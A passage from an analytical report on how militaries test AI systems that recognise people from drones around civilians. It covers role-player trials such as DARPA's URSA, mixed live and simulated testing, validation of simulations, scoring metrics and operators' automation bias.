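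Flying a drone at an exercise doesn't amount to a scored trial, however. Exercise staff write the role players' parts to train the unit. If the unit needs practice in calming an angry crowd, the role players form one, even if the drone's testers have already seen three. The testers would also need a tracker on each role player and some control over where people stand. Asking to repeat a scene five times would annoy a brigade commander who is trying to run a battle.

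### Consent and the limits of acting

Trials with people often count as human subjects research, so an institutional review board checks the risks to participants and how they give consent. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2025) defines this research as systematic work meant to produce generalizable knowledge, in which researchers obtain information about living people by interacting with them, or obtain identifiable private information about them. That probably includes a trial meant to show how recognition software behaves around people, but it might not include a one-off test to decide whether to buy a drone.

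The DARPA Triage Challenge is a medical contest in which drones and ground robots find and assess casualties from a distance. Its organisers had to solve many of the practical problems of testing military AI around civilians, although the contest does not involve targeting. Actors and manikins display simulated injuries in settings that can include darkness, smoke, rubble and contained fire. The organisers do not plan to include uncontrolled fire, hazardous materials or extreme temperatures. If a robot hits a casualty, the run ends at once. If it comes too close, officials stop it and decide whether it can safely continue. They can also cancel a run because of an actor's health. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) reports that the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the $1.5 million prize with drones and four-legged Spot robots.

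Teams need to work under the organisers' ethics approval to collect data on people at the events. Self-funded teams may not collect any other human data for the contest, because DARPA can't supervise them. DARPA suggests simulation as one alternative. These protections for participants can therefore lead developers to use artificial people instead of real ones.

Role players also can't fake every physical sign of injury or fear. An actor with a convincing rubber wound still has a healthy person's blood pressure, and one who crouches behind a wall on command won't have the shaking hands of someone who has just heard an explosion.

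### URSA and the search for hostile intent

DARPA's Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme relied on role players. It aimed to distinguish hostile people from innocent ones in cities before American troops met them, a much harder task than finding a person in an image. A human would still make the final decision about how to respond, according to the agency's summary, *URSA*.

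Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* explains how this was supposed to work. A drone spots an unknown person, gives a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and observes the response. It may do this several times before sending the responses to a human, with video and location data. Philip Root, the Army lieutenant colonel who managed the programme, compared it to a checkpoint, where a driver who passes a stop sign, and then a flare, gives the soldiers a little more information each time.

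The weak point is inferring intent from behaviour. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, Root described giving civilians every chance to leave, after which "anyone left would then have hostile intent". He qualified this almost immediately, saying that a person who stays outside might have a good reason, might be deaf, or might not hear the drone over the noise. Anger is no better as a sign. Root said that suspects who get angry under interrogation are often innocent, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at a drone close to their face. He also acknowledged that there was little data on how people react to drones, and that the system could make things worse by terrorising the population.

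DARPA brought lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and other academics into the URSA programme before it hired any companies. These advisers met every quarter and gave written guidance. One of them, Paul Scharre of CNAS, was comfortable with machines presenting facts to soldiers but less so with machines making judgments about people. A team from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did legal and ethical work for the programme, wrote in War on the Rocks' *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* that URSA "is not a weapons system". If so, the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 would not apply to it, even though its output could influence whether a soldier shoots. Getting ethical advice early was better than calling the lawyers at the end, but it couldn't supply the missing data on how frightened people behave.

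The first phase began in 2019. *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) lists four companies (Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems, SRI International and Soar Technology) with contracts worth a combined $22.6 million. Kitware, a computer-vision company on Soar Technology's team, reports that the phase had three teams and that only its own went on to the second phase. That team planned field tests from 2020 to spring 2022, using fixed cameras and cameras mounted on drones and ground robots.

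Ravenswood Solutions, a subcontractor that helped run the tests, says it screened 150 role players to act as hostile and non-hostile people and to react when the system tried to draw a response from them. It also says that writers prepared daily and hourly scenarios, and that staff tracked people, vehicles and equipment in real time, recorded video, and surveyed role players and observers. The surveys are a good idea because they can establish whether someone who kept walking had heard the warning, which tracking data can't show.

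The scenario writers had to decide, at least roughly, how innocent people would react, and that choice can skew the results. Suppose 30 of the 150 play fighters and 120 play residents (Ravenswood doesn't give the split). The drone tells everyone to go indoors, and 24 fighters and 12 residents ignore it. Two-thirds of those who ignore the warning are fighters, so ignoring it looks like a useful sign that someone is a fighter. Now suppose that in a real town with the same mix, 24 fighters again ignore the warning, but so do 48 residents, because they are deaf, angry, confused or looking for a child. Only one-third of those who ignore it are now fighters, although the software and the fighters' behavior have not changed.

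Repeating the warning helps less than one might expect, because a resident who is deaf will not hear the second message either.

In 2020, through a related effort called NEED, DARPA asked companies for a library of encounters that might reveal threats such as an ambush or a planted bomb. Route Fifty (2020) reports that instead of setting an accuracy target, DARPA intended to test these encounters at the URSA testbed and compare the results with those of people working unaided or with only passive machine detection. The comparison is sensible because every method faces the same imperfect actors, but it isn't entirely fair, because a method that relies on provoked reactions gains the most if the actors' reactions are tidier than real ones.

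Root said in 2019, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work", and the public accounts of the trials don't show whether it did. Bennett, a colonel who attended a demonstration in April 2023, wrote that the senior military police officers watching were "highly impressed" and were discussing further tests in training exercises. But their reaction is weak evidence that a system like this works. Neither Bennett nor Kitware nor Ravenswood gives an error rate or says how many innocent role players the system took for hostile.

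### Trials in real towns

Testers can avoid scripted residents by taking the sensors to a place where people live. In August 2019, research teams from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom held urban trials in New York City. The U.S. Army's *Researchers join forces; experiment with latest technologies to support future military operations* (2019) describes one experiment in which a soldier directed a robot with hand gestures and his gaze. The robot explored by itself, mapped its surroundings and located an object of interest. The map and the object's position then appeared on the soldier's augmented-reality headset.

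The team did this without GPS or motion capture, making it a demanding test of navigation. The Army's account does not include any attempt to sort passers-by into fighters and civilians. Testing that would have required the independent measurement the team deliberately left out, because the testers would otherwise have had no ground truth for the people on the street.

In a peaceful town, though, testers can get part of the ground truth with little work. If nobody there is a fighter, every box labeled "fighter" is wrong. If the drone films 5,000 passers-by and labels ten of them as fighters, its false-positive rate is 0.2%. Nobody has to wear a tracker. The testers only have to count the people in the video and check whether any of the ten are police officers or hunters, who may really be carrying guns.

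Testers can't measure recall in a real town, because there are no fighters to find, and sending actors with dummy rifles down an ordinary high street would probably bring the police. The residents are also at peace, so the trial shows how they shop and carry tools but not how they behave during shelling. Still, a real town has umbrellas, scaffolding poles, tripods and wheelchairs in combinations that a scenario writer wouldn't think of, and a system that often mistakes them for weapons isn't ready for a town at war.

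Privacy is harder to deal with in a real town than in a mock one. Testers can't get consent from everyone who might walk into view, and a warning posted in advance may change who goes out. Filming a public street from 200 metres may not capture identifiable private information, but following one woman home, or looking into courtyards, is much harder to defend. Blurring faces helps, but it changes the images the testers want to try the software on. A reasonable compromise is to run the software on the unblurred images aboard the drone, then save only its labels and a blurred recording.

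Testers start with better information at sea, because large merchant ships routinely broadcast their identity and position by radio. This gives a sensing-only trial in a shipping lane partial ground truth. But small fishing boats often carry no transmitter, and a system looking for fast attack boats seems more likely to confuse its targets with fishing boats than with container ships.

### What frightened people do and actors don't

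Role players are mostly healthy adults who know that the drone is harmless and that they will be fed. They don't run from a strike, search rubble for a relative or loot a shop because they haven't eaten for two days. The objection to using them is that civilians in war do these things, so a system tested only with role players has not been tested around the people it is most likely to harm.

How much this matters depends on what evidence the system uses. Fear affects software that finds people by their shape only through what it makes them do, and testers can tell actors to crouch, run or crowd into a doorway. Testers may get the mix of reactions wrong, or miss one they have never seen, but they can try many of them. For a system like URSA, the objection comes close to invalidating tests with actors, because the system's main evidence is how a person reacts to the drone, and an actor is either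 following a script or reacting in the knowledge that they are safe.

Role players can still expose serious faults, sometimes in very simple scenes. *DEVCOM ARL FY22 Industry Autonomy Technology Assessment (IATA) Final Report* (Childers, Millemaci and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day assessment of security robots from three companies at the Army Research Laboratory's site in Maryland. Actors walked set routes in a small mock town and along a wooded trail. They met, split up, crouched, carried objects and got in and out of vehicles. In the mock-town tests, the testers even told the companies what was about to happen and let them position the robot and zoom the camera.

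One company's robot struggled to detect people from the planned 140 metres. The testers moved it to about 70 metres, where it detected a person walking slowly but detected a brisk walker only once in four attempts. They eventually moved it to about 40 metres. Even there, one person was in view for around 20 seconds before the robot responded, and the robot consistently detected only one of three actors, a man about 1.88 metres tall. The testers suspected that the software had a minimum height for detecting people.

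They may well be right, but the tall man also wore a light grey shirt, while a shorter actor whom the robot missed wore white. Swapping the shirts would have helped separate the two explanations. Childers and colleagues also print the same results for this robot under the town and the trail. The run numbers and locations fit only the trail, so the robot's performance in the mock town is unclear.

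The assessment was small, and most of the evidence is observers' notes. Even so, if the testers' suspicion is correct, the robot would probably miss most children. The testers identified this possible problem using a few adults of different heights, and fear played no part in it.

The other robots did better but also had faults. One detected people at 140 metres almost as soon as they came into view, then lost track of a man when he crouched, although no grass was hiding him. Zooming in solved that. It also had trouble with shadows, and in the mock town its camera locked onto a door after the person it was following went behind a building. When he came out again, the robot tracked him as a new person, which could matter if an operator had already decided that he was a civilian. The third robot's infrared camera sometimes found people before its colour camera did, perhaps because of the position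 of the sun, but the testers ran out of time to check.

Failures with role players can mislead, just as successes can. Some failures are informative, since a robot that can't find a cooperative adult in daylight is unlikely to do better under fire. But the actors cause some false alarms. Suppose the testers save money by having young soldiers play the residents, and the software flags several of them, perhaps because they are all fit men with short hair and army boots who walk in step without noticing. It might not have flagged real residents. Before blaming the software, the testers should repeat the scenes with older people, other clothes and people who have never been in the army.

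Testers can also give role players goals instead of movements, such as getting bread home before dark or finding a missing brother. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones (2024)* describes a civilian trial that partly did this. Bystanders could act as they chose while one drone addressed them through a loudspeaker and another searched for victims. People secretly controlled the drones to make them seem fully autonomous, so the trial doesn't show how well software would have performed. But testers could use the same method to record how people react to a talking drone before anyone builds software to interpret those reactions. That would have been a useful first experiment for URSA.

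## Simulated civilians and mixed live and virtual trials

Testers can let a drone fire at simulated civilians, which they can't do with role players. They can watch the software pick the wrong person and see what it does as people nearby run away. They can then restart the scene and repeat it thousands of times, paying only for computer time.

Simulation also lets testers try more combinations than they can fly. They could fly only sixteen of their 1,024 combinations, but if each simulated scene takes a minute, ten computers can run all 1,024 in less than two hours. Sixteen of those scenes have a child carrying a pipe at dusk, so software with that fault would fail sixteen times, provided the simulated child, pipe and dusk look enough like real ones to trigger it.

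Makers of driverless cars turned to simulation for similar reasons. *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (Coley, Fulker and McConachie, 2019) cites a RAND estimate that such cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. By February 2019 Waymo had driven over 10 million miles on roads and over 7 billion in simulation. But Coley and colleagues point out that billions of miles on a quiet motorway wouldn't show that a car can cope with a crowded city. Likewise, a million simulated flights over calm streets wouldn't show that a military system can cope with crowded ones.

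Testers can also mix real and simulated elements, an approach called live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real equipment and people, virtual elements are simulated but controlled by a person, and constructive elements are run entirely by a computer. A volunteer could steer a virtual resident through the streets and decide whether to hide or run. The volunteer would improvise better than a program but, like a role player, would not face the danger a real resident would.

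### One flight over an empty range

Suppose the army wants to test an armed version of its drone that selects its own targets. The testers take out the munition and clear the range. They build a copy of the ground on a computer and add sixty simulated people, six of them fighters.

As the drone flies, it reports its position, height and camera angle many times a second. A computer on the ground works out which simulated people would be in view, leaves out anyone behind a wall, and sends the rest to a small processor on the drone. This processor draws them into the live video before the recognition software receives it. The software then scores and labels them as it would real people.

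When the software selects a target, the drone turns towards it and issues the command to fire, but releases no munition. The ground computer calculates where the munition would have landed and whom it would have hit. It then makes some survivors run and others go to help the wounded. Because the drone is still overhead, the testers can see whether the software now classifies the rescuers as fighters.

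Scoring is easy because the computer places every simulated person, so its log records each one's true position and nobody needs a tracker. The aircraft still flies for real, with gusts, vibration, a hot processor and a patchy radio link, all of which are hard to simulate well.

Drawing people into live video is much harder. If the drone flies at 15 metres per second and the drawn figures lag by a tenth of a second, each one appears about 1.5 metres out of place, which is enough to move someone from behind a wall to in front of it. Their shadows also have to match the real sun. If the range has no buildings, the computer has to draw those too, which makes most of the picture artificial.

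Testers can avoid all this by skipping the video and giving the software a list, such as "person, 40 metres north, walking". This tests everything the system does after recognition, but it can't show whether the software would mistake a resident for a fighter, because the testers have already labelled everyone on the list. They could mislabel one resident in fifty on purpose, but then they would have chosen the error rate themselves.

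### TACE and Project Zeus

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a system for mixed trials called TACE, short for Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex, Interactive Environments. It sits between the computer that selects an aircraft's actions and the autopilot that flies it. One part feeds simulated objects to that computer. Another part, the "watchdog", takes control if the aircraft leaves its area, gets too close to another aircraft or loses its radio link.

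The laboratory first flew TACE at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes a small drone that kept clear of real vehicles while interacting with simulated ones. Each simulated actor's behaviour depended on what it had detected or received from others. The behaviours included patrolling, pursuing, and avoiding threats and collisions. These are reasonable for a fighter or another drone, but simulating a resident looking for her son would require different behaviours.

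The team later flew ten test scenarios at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which two real hand-launched Lynx aircraft searched for a simulated vehicle driving round a loop. One aircraft detected the vehicle and passed its position to the other. As the second aircraft approached, it came too close to the first, and the watchdogs sent them to separate holding points, as the testers had intended. The aircraft's only camera was a low-resolution one for the pilot, and TACE appears to have supplied data about the vehicle, not pictures of it. The trial therefore tested searching, cooperation and range safety, but not recognition.

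The Air Force's test unit at Edwards flew TACE in February 2019, when a Lynx tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. "TACE controls what the autonomy computer sees," said Captain Riley Livermore, the unit's autonomy lead, in Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*. That July the unit tried TACE on a 12-foot jet for Skyborg, an Air Force research programme (Casem, 2019). In 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced that TACE would provide the watchdog and the mixed environments for Autonomy Prime, an Air Force programme for quickly testing companies' autonomy software. The laboratory also built simulators and small test aircraft for a programme that it says took AI pilots from simulated dogfights to a real F-16 in less than three years.

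Range safety has driven much of this work. The Navy's Atlantic Test Range, the first outside user, wanted only the function that keeps an aircraft inside its permitted airspace. The simulated objects Scheidt, Lutz and Thuloweit describe are mostly vehicles, aircraft and military forces. The design allows testers to add residents, but they would need pictures of the residents and a model of how they behave.

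Britain held a similar demonstration, Project Zeus, at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023. Over three days, ten small and medium-sized companies showed Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, how to combine a live range with a synthetic copy that had layers for conditions such as satellite navigation, weather and terrain. The UK government's *Project Zeus* (2023) calls the demonstration a success, but gives no figure for how closely the synthetic range matched the real one and doesn't mention simulated people. The companies also worked out what a permanent test bed would need, but the announcement doesn't commit the ministry to building one.

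Dstl's *TD4*, an earlier British tender from 2021, gives some idea of what the buyers wanted. It offered up to £480,000 for a live demonstration of a synthetic approach to testing an autonomous aircraft. It gave 30% of the technical marks for an innovative synthetic approach, 30% for novel analysis, 20% for combining several levels of integration and 20% for usefulness across land, sea and air. It gave no separate marks for explaining how bidders would check the simulation against reality.

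### The picture, the crowd and the reaction

A result with simulated civilians holds for real ones only if the software responds to simulated images as it would to real images, the simulated crowd moves as real crowds do, and the simulated people react realistically to the drone and the attack. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, if simulated residents look real but keep walking calmly after an explosion, the trial can't test what happens next.

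Researchers have measured the visual side of simulation best. In *Coarse-to-Fine Hierarchical Alignment for UAV-based Human Detection using Diffusion Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained software to find people in drone images, using 500 synthetic images and only 20 real ones. They then tested it on four collections of real images. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. A box the software draws around a person counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. The second column of scores is for software trained on synthetic images that the researchers had first altered to look more real.

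| Real images used for the test | Original synthetic training images | Altered synthetic training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Okutama-Action | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Manipal-UAV | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| VisDrone | 25.9 | 31.5 |
| Semantic Drone | 18.6 | 32.7 |

The original scores vary by a factor of more than three, so success on one set of real images doesn't reliably predict success on another. Some of that variation may be because some real images are harder than others. Li and colleagues also don't report how the software did on simulated test scenes, so the gap between simulated and real performance can't be calculated from the table. But changing only the synthetic images raised the score on Semantic Drone by 14.1 points, which suggests that the original synthetic images caused a good part of the shortfall.

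Making an image more realistic overall can also degrade the people in it. The first step of the alteration matched the colour, light and texture of whole images to real ones. Used alone, this step cut the Okutama score from 64.6 to 30.3 because it damaged the tiny human figures, though it helped on one of the other collections. A tester who judged the simulation by how natural the streets looked could easily miss the damage. Li and colleagues also note that a synthetic image might contain hundreds of pedestrians, while a real drone image typically has fewer than ten.

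These results are about training. In a trial, the question is whether software makes the same mistakes on simulated video as on real video. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, reports that researchers have studied this much less. It cites a study which suggests that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends seen in real ones. Simulated tests could therefore correctly show that the software gets worse at dusk but still give the wrong error rate. A false-positive rate of 2% at simulated dusk could be 1% or 6% at real dusk.

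For the movement of crowds, a common approach is the social force model, which treats each person as a particle that heads for a destination while other people and walls push it away:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{v^{*} - v}{\tau} + F_{\text{people}} + F_{\text{walls}}$$

Here $v$ is the person's velocity, $v^{*}$ is the velocity they want, $\tau$ is how long they take to adjust, and the two $F$ terms are the pushes. Modellers can film a railway station and check whether the simulated crowd has the right speeds, spacing and flow through doorways. This check is useful, but the model represents people only as dots moving on a map. Someone still has to animate the arms, bags and crouching that the recognition software responds to.

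The equation also does not specify where people want to go. In a calm street, home or the shops is a reasonable guess. After a strike, a mother may run towards the smoke because her son is there, and the model will move her realistically only if somebody has set that as her destination.

Evidence is weakest for this kind of reaction. Coley and colleagues named human behaviour as one of the main unsolved problems in simulating autonomous systems, on roads as well as in war, along with sensors and the physical environment. DARPA's URSA programme had the same problem. The gap between simulated and real behaviour is hard to measure, because that would require the same attack in simulation and in reality. Footage from real wars shows people running or freezing, but it rarely shows what they had heard or whom they were looking for.

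Testers who don't know how many residents would freeze during an attack can still measure how much that number affects the results. They might run the same attack with 10% of residents freezing, then with 60%. If the software's false-positive rate stays near 1%, a rough estimate of the true share is enough. If it rises to 8%, they need better data on how many people freeze, and they shouldn't report a single false-positive rate until they have that data.

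### Validation and its circle

Before testers rely on a simulation, they are supposed to validate it by comparing it with the real world. Verification is a separate check that the program does what its designers intended. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular use.

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows simulation of scenarios that are too dangerous to stage live. It forbids testers to validate a model with the data used to build it and requires them to estimate the uncertainty in the results. Where live data are missing, testers can use expert review, comparison with more detailed models, or sensitivity analysis, such as varying the share of simulated civilians who freeze. In some cases, the lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

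These rules are sensible, but simulated civilians are hard to check. Testers simulate the attack because they can't stage one, so they also have no data from a staged attack to compare with the simulation. Instead, they check it against an exercise or a peaceful street, where it does well, and then use it to simulate the attack.

One of the department's recommended measures makes the problem easy to see. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) scores the agreement between a model and reference data from 0 to 1:

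$$f = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_r}{s_r}\right)^2} \times e^{-\frac{(s_m - s_r)^2}{s_m s_r}}$$

The averages are $\bar{x}_m$ for the model and $\bar{x}_r$ for the reference data, and $s_m$ and $s_r$ measure how much the values in each vary. (The full formula adds a small allowance for the precision of the measurements.) Suppose role players take 20 seconds on average to get indoors after a warning, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and simulated residents take 22 seconds with the same spread. The model scores 0.92. If residents in a real war would take 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30, because some of them first look for their children, the same model would score 0.007 against those figures, but the testers see only its score against the role players.

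The guidebook combines this score with how much of the intended use the data cover and how authoritative the data are. Authority runs from 1 for expert judgment to 9 for data from real operations, and a model's overall score can't exceed the level of its best reference data. A model checked only on calm streets should score lower on coverage if its developers list attacks as part of the intended use.

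The authority scale works less well for people. Its middle levels describe equipment, from laboratory components through prototypes to complete systems. Role players filmed during a live trial of the finished drone would seem to count as "live system test data", at level 8, although only the drone is almost ready for war. If a scenario writer told the role players how to react, their behaviour is expert judgment, which belongs at level 1.

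The ban on reusing data doesn't prevent this either. If the same experts write the crowd model and the role players' instructions, the trial footage will be new but will reflect the model's assumptions, so the footage and the model will agree whether or not real residents behave that way.

Testers can reduce this circularity by validating parts of the simulation separately, as the department suggests when live data are scarce. They can compare simulated images with real video, and simulated walking with how people walk on a real street. Civilians' reaction to attack would then be the main part without support. The department also accepts combat data, so footage of real strikes could help if someone collects it in enough detail.

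### Searching for failures

A simulation that is too unreliable for estimating an error rate can still be good for finding errors. Researchers developed adaptive stress testing for aircraft collision-avoidance software. A search program varies details of a scene, such as a resident's posture or the light, and learns which changes bring the software being tested closer to a mistake, instead of waiting for failures to occur at random.

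Recognition software suits this well because it gives each person a score. If a resident's score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when he turns towards the drone, the program keeps him facing that way and tries something else, such as having him lift a pipe to his shoulder. To keep the search from producing absurd scenes, its designers have it look for the most probable route to a failure:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{among scenes that end in a failure}$$

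Here $x_t$ is what varies at step $t$, and $p(x_t)$ is its probability in the simulation. Suppose a failure occurs only when a resident lifts a pipe, which happens in 2% of scenes, and faces the drone, which independently happens in 25%. Both happen in 0.5% of scenes, so random testing would need about 200 scenes on average to find the failure. Another failure might need three independent events with a probability of 1% each, or one chance in a million. The search should favour the pipe failure, which is probably also the one developers should fix first. That ranking depends on the accuracy of the 2% figure, which may be a programmer's guess.

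A failure found this way is valuable because testers can check it without trusting the crowd model. They give a role player a pipe, ask him to lift it while facing the drone, and fly over. If the real software draws a box around him, the fault is real, even if the rest of the simulation was unrealistic. If it doesn't, the fault may lie in how the simulation drew the pipe.

A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the program may have stopped too early or the simulated pictures may be too clean to cause the mistake. More runs help with only some of this. The Department of Defense distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which testers can reduce by collecting more samples, from knowledge uncertainty, which they can reduce only by collecting new kinds of information. If simulated residents can't hold up a phone to film the drone, more runs won't show testers what the software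 will do when a real resident does.

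## Scoring a trial and testing the operator with the machine

To score the week in the mock town, the testers have to match the software's boxes to the role players' tracker records.

A tracker records a position on the ground, but a box marks an area of an image, so the testers have to work out where each role player should appear in each frame. If the tracker's clock and the camera's clock differ by half a second, someone running at four metres per second will appear two metres from the recorded position, and in a crowd another person may be standing at that recorded position.

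The testers also need a rule for when a box counts as being on someone. A common rule compares the software's box with the true outline and requires an overlap of at least 50%:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside either box}}$$

This rule works badly for the tiny figures in drone video. Suppose a resident is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the software's box is the right size but 4 pixels too far left. That box and the correct one share 120 pixels out of a combined 280, or 43%, so the match fails. An operator would see at once whom the box is on, but testers would score it as a false alarm on empty ground, not as a misidentified civilian. To count residents wrongly marked as fighters, testers should use a looser rule, such as choosing the person nearest the centre of the box.

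One detection box may cover both a fighter in a doorway and the resident beside him. If the scoring rule matches each box to only one person, that person will probably be the fighter, and the results will omit the resident. Testers should record everyone inside the box, especially if the drone will carry a weapon.

### One run, three error rates

Suppose two versions of the software process the same one-minute flight over twenty residents and a few fighters. Each resident is in view for 30 seconds, and the testers score ten frames a second, which gives 6,000 views of residents.

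Version A draws boxes around three residents, for 45, 12 and 3 frames, and the operator orders a simulated strike on the one boxed for 45 frames. Version B draws a box around only one resident, an old man with a walking stick, but keeps it on him for all 300 frames. The operator notices the stick and does not order a strike on him. With each version, the operator orders four simulated strikes in total.

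| What the testers count | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views of residents with a box on them | 60 of 6,000 (1%) | 300 of 6,000 (5%) |
| Residents boxed at least once | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Simulated strikes aimed at a resident | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

Version A looks five times better when scored per frame but three times worse when scored per person, and it is the only version that would have killed a resident. Frame counts help engineers find when something went wrong, but 300 frames of one old man are close to a single test repeated 300 times.

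The count of mistaken strikes is the measure closest to the harm, but it depends on the operator as well as the software. A platoon that never fires will never hit a resident, however poor its software. The error rate also depends on the denominator, since version A's mistaken strike is 25% of the strikes but affects 5% of the residents. A useful report gives both rates and the counts behind them.

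A box can also vanish for half a second and return to the same man, and the testers could count one error or two. They might merge appearances less than two seconds apart, but they should choose that cutoff before seeing the results.

Serious errors are rare, so near misses are worth recording. If the software draws a box around anyone who scores above 0.5, a resident who reaches 0.48 looks the same in the results as one who never passes 0.05. The testers can save each resident's highest score, how long any box stayed on them, and whether the software or the operator removed it. When the operator cancels a wrong box, the record should show a success for the crew and a failure for the software.

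### When a role player's status is disputed

Some people in a war are hard to classify. A man may cook for the fighters, a teenager may carry their messages, a shopkeeper may keep a rifle to deter looters, and a fighter may have just surrendered. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but lawyers disagree about what counts as direct.

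In the earlier table of 500 sightings, the software boxed 45 fighters and 9 civilians. Suppose 6 of those 45 sightings were of men playing the fighters' cooks and drivers. If the testers class them as civilians instead, the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3.3% (15 of 456) and precision falls from 83% to 72%, even though the software's output is the same.

The testers should settle each role player's status before the first flight, with legal advice and without the developer. If they decide afterwards, they'll be tempted to conclude that a man the system had marked was behaving suspiciously. For disputed cases, they can calculate the score both ways. The shopkeeper should count as a civilian even though he looks like a fighter, because the trial is partly meant to test whether such people can be told apart from fighters.

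### Automation bias

Operators are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but they may not. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People may act on its wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of similar age and with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

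To measure the two biases, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. They scored these in four ways:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participant switched | correct use | automation bias |
| Participant didn't switch | algorithm aversion | correct rejection |

The public followed wrong advice in 9% of these trials. Across all rounds with advice, cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

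That conclusion is open to doubt, because the cadets were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to guessing. People who can already see the answer have less reason to take advice. The "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had randomised accuracy separately. The cadets couldn't have known this, but they gave extra trust to advisers because of a label that was unrelated to accuracy. A favourable trial report could likewise make a platoon trust a system more.

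Testers can find out what the operator adds by showing the same video to operators without the boxes. Suppose operators alone mark 12 of 450 residents as fighters and the software alone marks 9. If operators using the software mark 2, each is correcting the other's mistakes. If they mark 15, the combination is worse than either alone, and a test of only the software would not have shown this.

### Why people miss rare things

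In a typical visual-search experiment, people look through hundreds of images, such as X-rays of luggage, and report whether each contains a target. The experimenter varies how often a target appears. In one mock baggage task, cutting targets from 50% of images to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

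In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials and one with targets in 40–60%. They report that in studies of this effect, making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more.

Most of the change seems to come from how much evidence people demand before reporting a target. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, $c$, from the ability to tell targets from other things, $d'$:

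$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of targets people report, $F$ is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who misses 10% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of non-targets has a $d'$ of about 2.6 and a $c$ of zero. If $c$ rises to 0.9 while $d'$ stays the same, that person misses 35% of targets but raises false alarms on only 1.5% of non-targets.

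Attention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only one, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

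Operators check the drone's boxes to find any that are wrongly on residents. Suppose testers put half the boxes in a trial on residents to collect plenty of data, and operators miss 10% of these mistakes. If 10 boxes in 1,000 are on residents in the field, the trial suggests that operators will miss one of the 10. But if operators miss 40% of mistakes when mistakes are rare, they will miss four. Miss rates from laboratory studies may not hold for drone operators, but testers should at least include some long sessions in which wrong boxes are rare.

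A trial in which nearly everyone is a fighter causes a different problem. Operators get into the habit of approving boxes because almost all of them are right, then keep that habit in a town full of residents, where a larger share of the boxes is wrong.

Feedback can change the direction of the effect. Testers usually tell operators how they did, while in war an operator may never learn who was in the box. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include more doubtful cases in it. An operator looking for fighters after most have left might similarly start mistaking residents for fighters. Researchers haven't found this effect reliably when people search cluttered scenes.

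Operators in a trial also know that nobody can be hurt. Some may approve boxes more casually than they would in war, while others may take extra care because their commander is watching. Testers can't remove this knowledge, but they can check whether consequences change operators' decisions by giving some crews a heavy penalty for each simulated strike on a resident. If those crews approve far fewer boxes, the original error rate depended partly on the low stakes.

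### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

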